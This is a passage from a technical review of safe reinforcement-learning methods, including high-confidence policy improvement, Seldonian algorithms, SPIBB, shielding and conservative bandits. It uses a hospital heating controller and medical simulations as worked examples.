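The hospital gets new logs every day and may want to improve its policy more than once. For this, Thomas and colleagues propose Daedalus, which they named after the mythical craftsman who told his son Icarus to be careful. Daedalus keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories.
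2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set.
3. Choose a candidate from the search set and test it once.
4. If it passes and has a higher estimated performance than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

If a candidate policy fails the test, Daedalus keeps the test set and adds to it, so the next candidate has a better chance of getting a useful bound. Daedalus discards the test set after a success because its records were used to choose the policy that will run, and that policy produces the records for the next search.

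The limit of δ applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability that at least one policy below M joins the list is at most

min(1, kδ).

With δ at 0.05, the limit after 10 rounds is min(1, 10 × 0.05), or 50%. After 20 rounds it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A company that retrains its advertising policy every day would reach that point in 20 days.

The conference paper gives the limit as min(1, 2δ), which would be only 10% for any number of rounds. Thomas's thesis gives the correct formula, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper. Thomas adds that the corrected limit may be higher than necessary. If the rounds were independent, the risk over ten rounds would be at most about 40%, as in the earlier example of ten tests. But the rounds share search records, and he does not say whether the 40% limit still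 holds.

The hospital could keep its total risk over ten rounds at 5% by setting δ to 0.5% in each round. Each candidate would then need about two and a half times as many test records, according to the t-test formula. The hospital could also raise M after each success. Thomas and colleagues keep M at the initial policy's estimated performance, so a later policy can be worse than the one it replaces and still meet the requirement.

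The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. The proof does not fully cover this variant once the policy has changed, because old test records can then influence candidates that are later tested on those same records. Thomas and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller than the safety margin in the concentration inequality. This argument is weaker for the bootstrap, which has little safety margin.

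### How many trajectories the tests needed

Thomas and colleagues set δ to 5% and tested the methods on three tasks: a simplified version of the four-by-four gridworld with at most ten steps, Mountain Car, and a digital marketing task involving website advertising.

The table gives the smallest reported numbers of trajectories with which a single test led to a change of policy. The Mountain Car figures come from the conference paper and the others from the thesis.

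| Task | Bootstrap | Concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 50, with cross-validation | 700 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 900, or 400 with cross-validation |
| Digital marketing | 1,000 | A few thousand |

On Mountain Car, the t-test needed more data than the bootstrap but less than the concentration inequality. With 5,000 trajectories, an optimal policy passed with all three bounds.

These figures are rough, because each experiment used only a few dataset sizes. On Mountain Car the main sizes were 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, so the concentration inequality might have allowed a policy change with somewhat fewer than 900. The marketing figures are the least certain, because the thesis gives them in its text but its plotted results for a single test start at 10,000 trajectories.

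Repeating the test made better use of the data. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car and either of the approximate bounds, a single test led to an average performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2, which repeats the test, reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each better policy produces data more like what still better policies would produce, which makes the next estimate more precise.

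Policies below M rarely passed the test. None passed in any gridworld or digital marketing trial, and on Mountain Car the error rate was below 0.6% for every version of Daedalus2, compared with the 5% allowed. The marketing result is weak evidence by itself because each version ran only ten times, and a version with a 5% error rate would have about a 60% chance of making no errors in ten runs.

The tasks also made errors less likely because the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement. The one in gridworld scored only 0.22 on the same scale. A search that starts from a poor policy can easily find a better one, so the test may have had few bad candidates to reject. The hospital's controller already works tolerably well, so more of the candidates to replace it would probably be worse.

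### What the guarantee leaves out

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the guarantee because it never returns a bad policy, but it never improves anything either. Thomas therefore looks for algorithms that satisfy the guarantee and often return good policies. Only experiments can show how often a method returns a good policy.

The guarantee also does not mean that a returned policy is good with probability 1 − δ. Thomas shows this with a counterexample. Suppose the best possible heating policy would score 120, but the hospital sets M to 150. An algorithm ignores the records, returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and returns an arbitrary policy the other 5%. It satisfies the guarantee for δ = 0.05 because it returns a policy below M only 5% of the time, even though every policy it returns is below M.

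A real safety test uses the records, but the same gap can appear in a milder form. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each test one candidate. In 900 of them the candidate is slightly worse than the old controller, and 5% of these, or 45, pass by luck. In the other 100 the candidate is better, and half of these, or 50, pass. Only 4.5% of all the hospitals receive a bad policy, which satisfies the guarantee, but 45 of the 95 released policies, or 47%, are bad.

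With 95% confidence, the algorithm will return either a good policy or none. The hospital should therefore give a pass less weight if the search seldom finds good candidates. Thomas renamed the method "safe policy improvement" in his thesis because the original name wrongly implied that it would improve the policy with high confidence. Conservative policy iteration, an older method, does guarantee improvement when the current policy is far enough from the best one, but it needs much more data.

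The guarantee limits how often a bad policy passes, but not how bad that policy may be. A policy just below M has the best chance of passing by luck, while one far below it will usually fail. But a very bad policy can pass if the records lack the situations in which it does harm and the test uses an estimate that can be too high, as in the sepsis example. The guarantee also assumes accurate records and a system that does not change.

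### The cost in data

If one day of heating counts as a trajectory, collecting the 900 trajectories needed for Mountain Car would take two and a half years, and the oldest logs might no longer match how the building behaves.

Thomas and colleagues answer this objection by allowing the approximate bounds. They call a method that uses the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because its safety depends on an assumption that is reasonable but false. On Mountain Car, the bootstrap cut the requirement from 900 trajectories to 50, equivalent to about seven weeks of heating. They point out that medical researchers routinely rely on bootstrap bounds. They also argue that changes in real systems over time may cause larger errors than assuming a normal distribution does.

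The first argument is somewhat convincing, and the low error rates on the three tasks support it. The second is weaker, because an error from a changing building does not cancel an error from an approximate bound, and both can make the same bad policy look good. An approximate bound is easier to defend if the hospital can quickly notice and reverse a bad policy than if one mistake could kill a patient.

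The approximate bounds also do not solve the problem of long trajectories, such as the heating controller's 288 decisions a day. Thomas writes that many problems are still out of reach, especially those with long trajectories or a new policy very different from the old one. The data objection therefore has a good answer for a website with ten visits per person, but not for the heating controller.

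While the hospital waits for enough records, it uses more energy than it would under a better policy, but its patients are no worse off than before. Many sepsis patients die under the existing treatment, so a long wait for a better policy could also lead to deaths that the policy would have prevented.

### Letting the user define the harm

A test of average performance can pass a policy that saves energy but overheats an operating theatre more often. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended the method in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* so that the user can choose which harm to limit. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.

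The user supplies a measure g that is above zero when a policy behaves in an undesirable way. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

and returning no solution always counts as acceptable. For reinforcement learning, they use

g(π) = average harm under π − average harm under π₀.

The hospital could score each day as 1 if the theatre became too warm and 0 if it did not. The algorithm would then have at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that makes such days more frequent. The engineers only need to recognise a bad day in the logs, not know which policies would cause one. The 2015 method is the special case in which the harm is a fall in the main score.

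The user can set several limits, each with its own δ. If the hospital sets one for the theatre and one for cold wards, both at 5%, the chance of breaking at least one can be as high as 10%. The hospital can instead combine the two in a single measure. The framework does not protect against harms nobody thought to list. It also limits only average harm, so a policy that passes may still overheat the theatre, as long as it does so no more often than the old controller.

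#### The diabetes simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a patient uses a formula called a bolus calculator to decide how much insulin to inject. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The algorithm adjusted the calculator for a simulated patient, with the goal of improving blood sugar control without making low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy.

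The algorithm compares a short list of possible changes without splitting the records. It uses the t-test, with a correction that makes the bounds hold for the whole list at once. Thomas and colleagues note that this works mainly when the user already has a few ideas for improvement.

They also avoided the long products of importance weights. The algorithm learns a probability distribution over policies and draws one policy from it for each day, so the weight of a day is a single ratio, however many decisions the day contains. The hospital could similarly draw one set of target temperatures each morning. It would first need logs from days on which the old settings varied at random, and it would be choosing among simple daily plans instead of controlling every five-minute step.

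For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran a standard algorithm that returned the policy with the highest estimated score. Although the score penalized low blood sugar, the algorithm often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it began to improve the treatment with one to five months of data. Zero errors in 200 trials suggests a true error rate below about 1.5% for a given amount of data, well within the 5% limit.

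*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of this work, examines the delay the guarantee causes. For one simulated adult, the standard algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies avoided an increase in low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm started to return policies somewhat later, a delay the paper calls relatively minor. A patient using the standard algorithm would not know that it needed 75 days of data, and would have no protection before then.

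The earlier paper also reports that without one technique for reducing the variance of the estimates, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned harmful policies, though well under 5% of the time. The perfect record in the later experiment is therefore better than the method guarantees. Thomas and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of principle and do not propose either algorithm for direct clinical use.

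### Keeping the old policy where the evidence is unclear

The methods so far accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole. A candidate that is clearly better for most visitors to a website may fail because its effect on the rest is uncertain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy abstain in uncertain cases, where the old policy decides instead. The method covers a single choice between two options, such as which of two advertisements to show.

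They divide the search set in half. On one half, they find the policy with the highest estimated performance and collect the others that do nearly as well. They make each of these abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one. On the other half, they choose among the resulting policies by a score in which abstaining gets the expected score of a random choice between the two options, plus a small bonus. Where the chosen policy abstains, they use the old policy's choice.

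Suppose the near-best policies all show advertisement B to visitors under 40 but differ in what they show older visitors. The candidate would show B to the younger group and keep the old policy for older visitors. Keeping the old policy there also helps the candidate pass the test, which estimates the difference between the candidate and the old policy. That difference is exactly zero for older visitors, so they add no noise to the estimate.

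A larger bonus makes the candidate abstain more and stay closer to the old policy. Sawarni and colleagues try five bonuses between 0 and 0.2, test the candidates in order and return the first that passes. Because there are five tests, they apply the Bonferroni correction and allow each one a 1% chance of error. The bound assumes a normal distribution, so it holds only approximately.

They compared the method with two versions of the 2015 method, one using the t-test and the other a variant of the capped bound. A simpler alternative chose the policy with the highest estimated performance and tested it once against the old one. They set δ to 5% and used synthetic data, with 200 to 5,000 records and five facts about each person.

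With 500 records or fewer, the simpler alternative did best. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved on the old policy most often, and the policies it passed had the largest average improvement. Its error rate stayed at or below 5% across more than 2,000 repetitions. The simpler alternative used the same kind of test without abstaining, so the comparison suggests that abstaining itself helps once there are enough records. With few records, the harm from dividing the search set again and running five stricter tests may outweigh the benefit of abstaining.

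These results show that the 2015 method can reject improvements that a better choice of candidate would allow. They do not show how large the gain would be on real records, where the effect of each option may be less regular than in the synthetic data. The method would also have to be extended before it could control a heating plant, because it handles only single decisions between two settings.

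## Limiting how far a new policy may depart from the old one

Engineers can run a safety test on a candidate policy after the search has produced it. They can also restrict the search so that it only produces policies close to the old one. Some methods limit the size of each change. Others allow large changes only where there are many records, and no change where there are few.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

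Ordinary learning switches in every state to the action with the highest estimated value. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, point out how little protection this gives. If the value estimates are wrong by at most ε, performance can still fall by up to

2γε / (1 − γ).

Scaled performance lies between 0 and R, the largest possible reward for one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and errors of at most 1% of R, the formula allows performance to fall by as much as 1.98R, nearly twice the whole range.

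Their method, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way from the old policy to the proposed one. It mixes the two as Thomas and colleagues did in their search, with a share α for the proposed policy and 1 − α for the old one. If α is 0.01, the controller follows the proposed policy at about one decision in a hundred, so the building spends nearly all its time in states that the old policy also visits. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that this helps because value estimates made for one policy can predict the performance of another if both lead to similar states.

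The improvement bound depends on the policy advantage, A. This is the average amount by which the proposed policy's actions beat the old policy's, in the states that the old policy visits. In a simplified form, the gain is at least

α / (1 − γ) × (A − 2αR / (1 − γ)).

For small α, the gain grows roughly in proportion to α, while the penalty grows with α². If A is positive, a small enough step will therefore improve performance, even if the proposed policy is worse in some states. The step with the best guarantee is α = (1 − γ)A / 4R, which ensures a gain of at least A² / 8R.

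That step is tiny. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a controller acting every five minutes looks roughly eight hours ahead, and A is 1% of R. Then α is 0.000025, so the hospital's controller would follow the proposed policy in one decision out of 40,000, or about once every four and a half months. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125% of R, and doubling the step reduces the guaranteed gain to zero.

The hospital would also have to know that A is positive. If each sampled advantage can lie anywhere between −R and R, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality requires about 295,000 independent samples to estimate A to within half its size with 95% confidence. Those samples are enough for one step, and it would take 800 such steps to guarantee a gain of 1% of R.

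The samples must also start from states drawn from a distribution the engineers choose. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that this is a much stronger assumption than learning from experience that nobody can undo. A simulator allows such restarts, but a building does not. A practical drawback is that the controller has to keep every policy proposed along the way, because the method ends with a random mixture of them all, as *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes.

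A larger step may gain much more than the bound guarantees. But Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example can be built in which their full bound is exact, so the bound can't be improved in general.

### Trust regions

Two popular algorithms still limit each step but do not require it to be tiny. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) limits how much the action probabilities of successive policies differ, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round. These limits are also hyperparameters, which engineers usually choose by trial.

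*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) explains why the guarantee can fail with neural networks. Both algorithms derive from conservative policy iteration, whose proof needs accurate values for essentially every state and action. A table can hold such values for a small problem, but a neural network has to generalise from some states to others, and its errors can make performance oscillate or settle at a poor level even when every step is small.

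A limit measured from the latest policy also moves with each round of learning. If each round may raise an action's probability by 20%, ten rounds can raise it from 10% to 62%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that, when learning from stored records, such a limit eventually leads to the same policy as having no limit. Measuring from the original policy avoids this but is too conservative, because it restricts actions with plenty of data as tightly as untried ones.

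Eshwar and colleagues try to restore the guarantee by changing how the algorithm estimates values. Their estimates never decrease from one round to the next and never exceed the policy's true value. Performance may still fall between rounds, but it cannot fall below the latest estimate. This lower bound is useful to the hospital only if it is close to the old controller's performance, and the first estimate may be far lower.

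The proof also assumes that the algorithm can check its conditions in every state, which requires a model of the system. In simulated robot tasks with neural networks, the estimates were only "frequently" below the measured returns. The conservative version of the method learned slowly on a task with rare rewards, though it often found better final policies there.

### The worst plausible model

A limit on step size does not depend on what the records contain. An alternative is to build a model of the system from the records, along with other models that are consistent with them, and then search for a policy that does well in every model.

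What "does well" means matters a great deal. Suppose the records leave two possibilities open, a clean heat exchanger and a clogged one.

| Policy | Score if clean | Score if clogged | Lowest score | Smallest gain over the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 60 | 60 | – |
| X | 90 | 70 | 70 | −10 |
| Y | 110 | 62 | 62 | +2 |

An algorithm that maximises the lowest score chooses X, which is worse than the old policy if the exchanger is clean. In 2016 Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed maximising the smallest gain instead:

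maximise over π: the minimum over plausible models M of [J(π, M) − J(π₀, M)].

This is the same as minimising the worst regret, where regret is the amount by which the new policy falls short of the old one. The result is Y, which is better than the old policy in both cases.

Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) left one of Petrik and colleagues' approximations out of a comparison. That approximation assumes the model is exactly right about the old policy's transitions, and its safety test kept failing.

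A simpler approximation, reward-adjusted learning, subtracts κ / √n from the reward of an action with n records, where κ is a hyperparameter. The penalty is 0.09κ for an action with 120 records and 0.58κ for one with 3 records. The algorithm can still choose the rare action if its estimated value is high enough.

### Keeping the old policy where the records are thin

Laroche and colleagues were concerned with policies that run on many devices at once and are hard to patch. Their method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), forbids changes that the records do not support. It does for a series of decisions roughly what abstaining does for a single one:

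1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Build a model from the recorded transitions and average rewards.
3. Where an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, keep its old probability.
4. Give the rest of the probability in that state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
5. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

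Suppose the old heating controller varies its choice on cold mornings between low, medium and high water temperatures, and N is 20.

| Action | Old probability | Records | Estimated value | Ordinary learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 120 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 45 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

Ordinary learning would always choose the high setting, based on only three records. SPIBB keeps the probability of the high setting at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the medium setting, which is the better of the two settings that have enough records.

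Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser version that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It gives the same result here, but if the high setting's estimate were 3 instead of 10, it would drop that setting and choose medium every time. The looser version has no proof of safety, but it usually did better in their tests.

The counts in the example do not match the old policy's probabilities, as might happen if an earlier controller produced most of the records. The proof assumes that the old policy produced them. When Laroche and colleagues used records from a random policy instead, both versions still beat the alternatives, though they were not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and a low N.

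Sometimes nobody can write down the old policy, as with doctors' treatment decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimated it from the records and found little loss of performance. The simplest estimate is the share of visits to a state in which each action was taken. In the example, this gives 71%, 27% and 2%. These figures describe whoever produced the records, which may not be the controller now in use.

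### The permitted shortfall

SPIBB guarantees that

P(J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the permitted shortfall. For a system with m states and k actions,

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √(2 ln(2mk × 2ᵐ / δ) / N) − estimated gain.

V is the largest possible size of a policy's value, and the estimated gain is the improvement the model predicts. If this gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the formula guarantees a real improvement. Otherwise, the guarantee allows the new policy to be worse than the old one. Halving the first term requires four times as many records of every action the algorithm may freely change.

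For a given V, the shortfall grows only in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the policy's planning horizon, whereas the amount of data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. For the heating controller, however, putting numbers into the formula gives a less promising result than this comparison suggests.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) did so in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* for Wet Chicken, a simulated task with only 25 states and five actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The old policy scores about 30 and the best possible policy 43. Limiting the first term to 8 points with δ at 5% requires an N of about 2.07 million. Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which fits their formula only if δ is 95%. With either figure, the method would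 need far more than ten million records before it changed anything.

SPIBB performed best in tuning with N = 7. At that setting, the first term of the guarantee is about 4,300 points, in a task whose returns lie between 0 and 80. The guarantee therefore sets no useful limit on the loss, and only experiments can justify using SPIBB with a small N.

### What the experiments found

Laroche and colleagues ran their first test on a five-by-five grid in which a move went the intended way 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated records, trained a policy and measured its true performance. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, which is closer to what a hospital would worry about.

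Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic one, sometimes even from very large sets of records. The old policy took some actions so rarely that a large set might contain only one or two examples of them, and the algorithm built its policy on those. The looser version of SPIBB outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs, and the strict version did slightly worse than the looser one. The split-and-test procedure was nearly safe, but its policies fell well short of the best one. An algorithm that maximised the lowest score learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

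Reward-adjusted learning matched the looser version on average when κ was 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or more it too ignored the goal. Some runs were catastrophic even at the best setting. The hospital could find that narrow range only by trying the resulting policies.

Laroche and colleagues then generated random problems with 50 states and varied the quality of the old policy. When the old policy was very good, only the two SPIBB versions were safe in the worst 1% of runs, if the small losses that the guarantee permits are counted as safe. When it was poor, ordinary learning performed better on average and was safer than SPIBB, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious when it had few records, but it caught up as the number of records grew.

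For larger problems, they combined the method with a neural network and tested it on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice, and they replaced the count with a sum of similarities to recorded states. Over 300 runs, an ordinary network learned policies that were clearly worse than the old one on average. With N at 1 or more, SPIBB improved the average, and with N at 8 or more it also improved the worst 10% of runs. A hospital would have to decide how similar two mornings must be before one counts as evidence about the other, and if its definition were too loose, SPIBB would treat untried actions as if they had already been tried.

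### The soft version and its broken proof

A sharp threshold treats 19 records very differently from 20. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced it with a budget for change in each state:

sum over actions of e(s, a) × |new probability − old probability| ≤ ε.

The uncertainty e falls in proportion to 1 / √n, where n is the number of records. In the heating example, with e set to 1 / √n, moving 0.1 of probability from low to medium uses 0.024 of the budget, while moving the same amount from low to high uses 0.067. The policy can therefore take a rare action slightly more often, but this uses more of the budget than the same increase in a common action. Nadjahi and colleagues found that this soft version beat the original in average performance and safety.

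They also gave a proof of safety that assumes uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. On average, the uncertainty about the next state and action must be less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty. If γ is 0.95, uncertainty can grow by up to about 5% per step.

Scholl and colleagues disproved the assumption with a simple example. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two other states with equal probability. If the records contain 100 visits to the first state, they contain about 50 to each of the others. The uncertainty rises from 1 / √100 to about 1 / √50, an increase of 41%. The example is not unusual, since any action with several possible results divides the records among them. On the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

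Their repair adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy's actions must have an average value at least as high as the old policy's, estimated from the recorded returns that followed those actions. The new policy then falls short of the old one by at most εG / (1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible size of a return. The proof assumes that the returns are independent, but returns from overlapping parts of one run are not.

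Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired method on Wet Chicken with settings that gave a meaningful guarantee. They compared it with DUIPI, an older method that lowers each value estimate according to its estimated variance. The old policy scored 29.5. The table shows the mean of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, with the repaired method represented by the tighter of its two versions.

| Recorded steps | Repaired method | Its guaranteed minimum | DUIPI | Its estimated minimum |
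|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The minimums held in every run, but the repaired method gained little with 100,000 steps, and a million steps at five minutes each would take nine and a half years. DUIPI's minimums are much closer to its results, but calculating them requires assuming a normal distribution and ignoring how errors in different estimates are related.

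With settings tuned for performance alone, another soft variant had the best average and worst-case results of the SPIBB family. It has no proof of safety, and its best setting for δ was 1, which requires no confidence. The tuning also used the simulator. These results show that limiting change can work well when somebody has already found good settings, but this is weaker support than a guarantee.

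### Decision points

Decision Points RL, a method from 2024, selects in advance the states and actions that appear often in the records, which it calls decision points. It changes the policy only there and follows the old policy everywhere else. Its bound therefore does not grow with the total number of states and actions, whereas SPIBB's contains the term 2ᵐ. This suits a hospital where a few situations recur every day among thousands of rare ones, but it does not improve decisions in the rare situations, which may include the most dangerous.

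### Shielding the old policy as well

SPIBB follows the old policy where records are scarce, so it relies on that policy being safe there. If the old controller sometimes overheats an operating theatre, SPIBB may preserve that behaviour because it is rare. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions from both the old policy and the new one.

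The engineers list the unsafe states and the target states. The algorithm then computes an interval for the probability of each transition and assumes the worst values in each interval. It blocks an action if, even with the safest possible choices afterwards, the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state is too low.

Suppose an action led to an overheated theatre in 2 of 100 records and to a safe target in the other 98. If each interval has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the margin is √(ln(2 / 0.001) / 200), or about 0.195. The worst plausible risk is then 21.5%, so a shield with a 20% limit blocks the action. With 10,000 records and the same 2% rate, the worst plausible risk is about 4%, so the shield allows it.

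When an action is blocked, its probability under the old policy is split equally among the allowed actions. In the heating example, blocking the high setting changes the old probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SPIBB then starts from this altered policy and can move all the probability to the medium setting.

Galesloot and colleagues ran shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI 1,000 times on each of four simulated tasks. The shield generally helped most when there were few records and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, whatever the number of records. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies that were learned from few records stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

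The comparison favours the shield somewhat, because the shielded versions also had information about which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible. The guarantee covers the risk from each state onwards, assuming safe choices afterwards, but ignores risks already taken, so a policy that takes one permitted risk after another could exceed the limit over a whole run. The limit is also difficult to set. With more records, the intervals narrow and the shield allows more actions, which made the shielded old policy worse on some tasks.

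### When the old policy or the records are poor

All these methods gain safety by staying near the old policy, so they inherit its faults. Because the hospital's controller never varies its action in a given state, SPIBB would return it unchanged, however wasteful it is. Scholl and colleagues avoided this problem by making their old policy act at random some of the time, and the hospital would have to do the same.

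A high count also does not mean the records are accurate. If a sensor has read two degrees too low for three years, all 10,000 records from that period contain the same error, but every method described here treats them as strong evidence.

The learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients relied on cases that hardly occur in the records. Because SPIBB counts cases, it would have kept the doctors' choices there. But it cannot correct for causes that nobody recorded. If doctors often use both a moderate and a high dose but save the high one for patients who look worse, both doses pass the threshold and SPIBB favours the moderate one because it seems safer. More records of the same kind would not correct this mistake and would make it look better supported.

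New records can at least fill the gaps. In the heating example, the strict version of SPIBB keeps using the high setting on one cold morning in five, so after about 85 more such mornings it should have the 20 records it needs. The looser version may have stopped using that setting based on three records, and it would then collect no more records for checking that decision. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the looser version may lose its advantage when a system learns repeatedly from new batches of records.

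## Learning on the live system within a loss budget

If the hospital's old controller has never run the chillers in a certain combination, its logs cannot show how well that combination works. The hospital has to try it on the wards to find out, so it must decide how much loss to accept from such trials.

### A budget that the old policy fills

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new content on its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its choice has no effect on later rounds. One option is the default, and the company knows its average reward, μ₀, from long use. After every round t, the program must satisfy

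m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where m₁ is the average reward of the option chosen in round 1, and so on, and α is the share that the company is willing to lose. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

Suppose the initial policy earns a reward of 100 per round and α is 0.05. Over 200 rounds it would earn 20,000, so the learner must earn at least 19,000. The learner can therefore lose 1,000, which equals ten rounds with no reward. It cannot start with those ten rounds, because the rule applies after every round. Each round with the initial policy adds 5 to the loss budget, and a round with no reward removes 95, so the first such round can come no earlier than round 20 and the second no earlier than round 40.

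| A trial pays | Change in the budget | Rounds with the initial policy to cover it | Trials possible in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −95 | 19 | 10 |
| 60 | −35 | 7 | 25 |
| 80 | −15 | 3 | 50 |
| 110 | +15 | none | no limit |

An option with a reward of 110 adds three times as much to the budget as the initial policy does, so finding one such option can allow many further trials.

The learner does not know these payments in advance. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), therefore repeats four steps:

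1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound for each option's average reward.
2. Propose the option with the highest upper bound.
3. Use the lower bounds to compute the smallest plausible budget if the program accepts the proposal.
4. Accept the proposal if that budget is zero or more. Otherwise use the default.

An untried option has a lower bound of zero, so the program must be able to afford a first trial that pays nothing.

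With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule holds after every round. The proof assumes that each option's average reward stays the same and that the random variation around it is independent and rarely extreme. The guarantee covers only average rewards, so bad luck can still push the money received below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards received, in a setting where the default's reward is known and constant.

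*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a looser rule that applies only at set checkpoints, such as every few days. If the checkpoints in the example were 40 rounds apart, the learner could score nothing in its first two rounds and still reach the required 3,800 points by round 40. Until then, it would be below the stricter rule's minimum.

### The cost in learning speed

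Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For an ordinary bandit algorithm with K alternatives and n rounds, regret grows roughly in proportion to √(nKL), where L is a term that grows slowly with n. Conservative UCB adds an amount of the order of

KL / (αμ₀).

Halving α doubles this extra loss. But it grows much more slowly with n than ordinary regret, so it matters less the longer the run. Wu and colleagues proved that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better.

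A simpler method uses the default until the budget can cover the largest loss an ordinary algorithm is likely to make over the whole run, then starts to explore. This can multiply regret by about 1 / (αμ₀) instead of adding to it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the default averages 0.5 and α is 0.1, regret can be about 20 times higher.

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with an average reward of 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α at 10%, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. An older method that had to satisfy the limit only in the last round had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds.

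### When a bad trial has lasting effects

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only one round, but in reinforcement learning its effects can last. If a learner lets the hospital get too cold overnight, the patients stay cold for some time even after the old controller takes over in the morning. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that returning to the initial policy, here the old controller, may therefore not start to rebuild the budget at once.

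The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and every transition between states, and proposes the policy that would do best if the most favourable values were true. It then uses pessimistic values to estimate the total reward from this policy and all the policies it has already run. If that total is still at least (1 − α) times what the initial policy would have earned, the proposed policy runs for a period. Otherwise the initial policy runs, and its data also improve the model.

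With high probability, the limit on expected reward holds at every step. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A burnt-out compressor or a patient's death violates the second assumption, because no later action can reverse either one.

The algorithm may have to spend on the order of √T of its T steps on the initial policy. In the bandit problem, this number stays roughly constant as T grows. In problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, it grows only with the logarithm of T. In all these cases, regret grows at about the same rate as without the limit.

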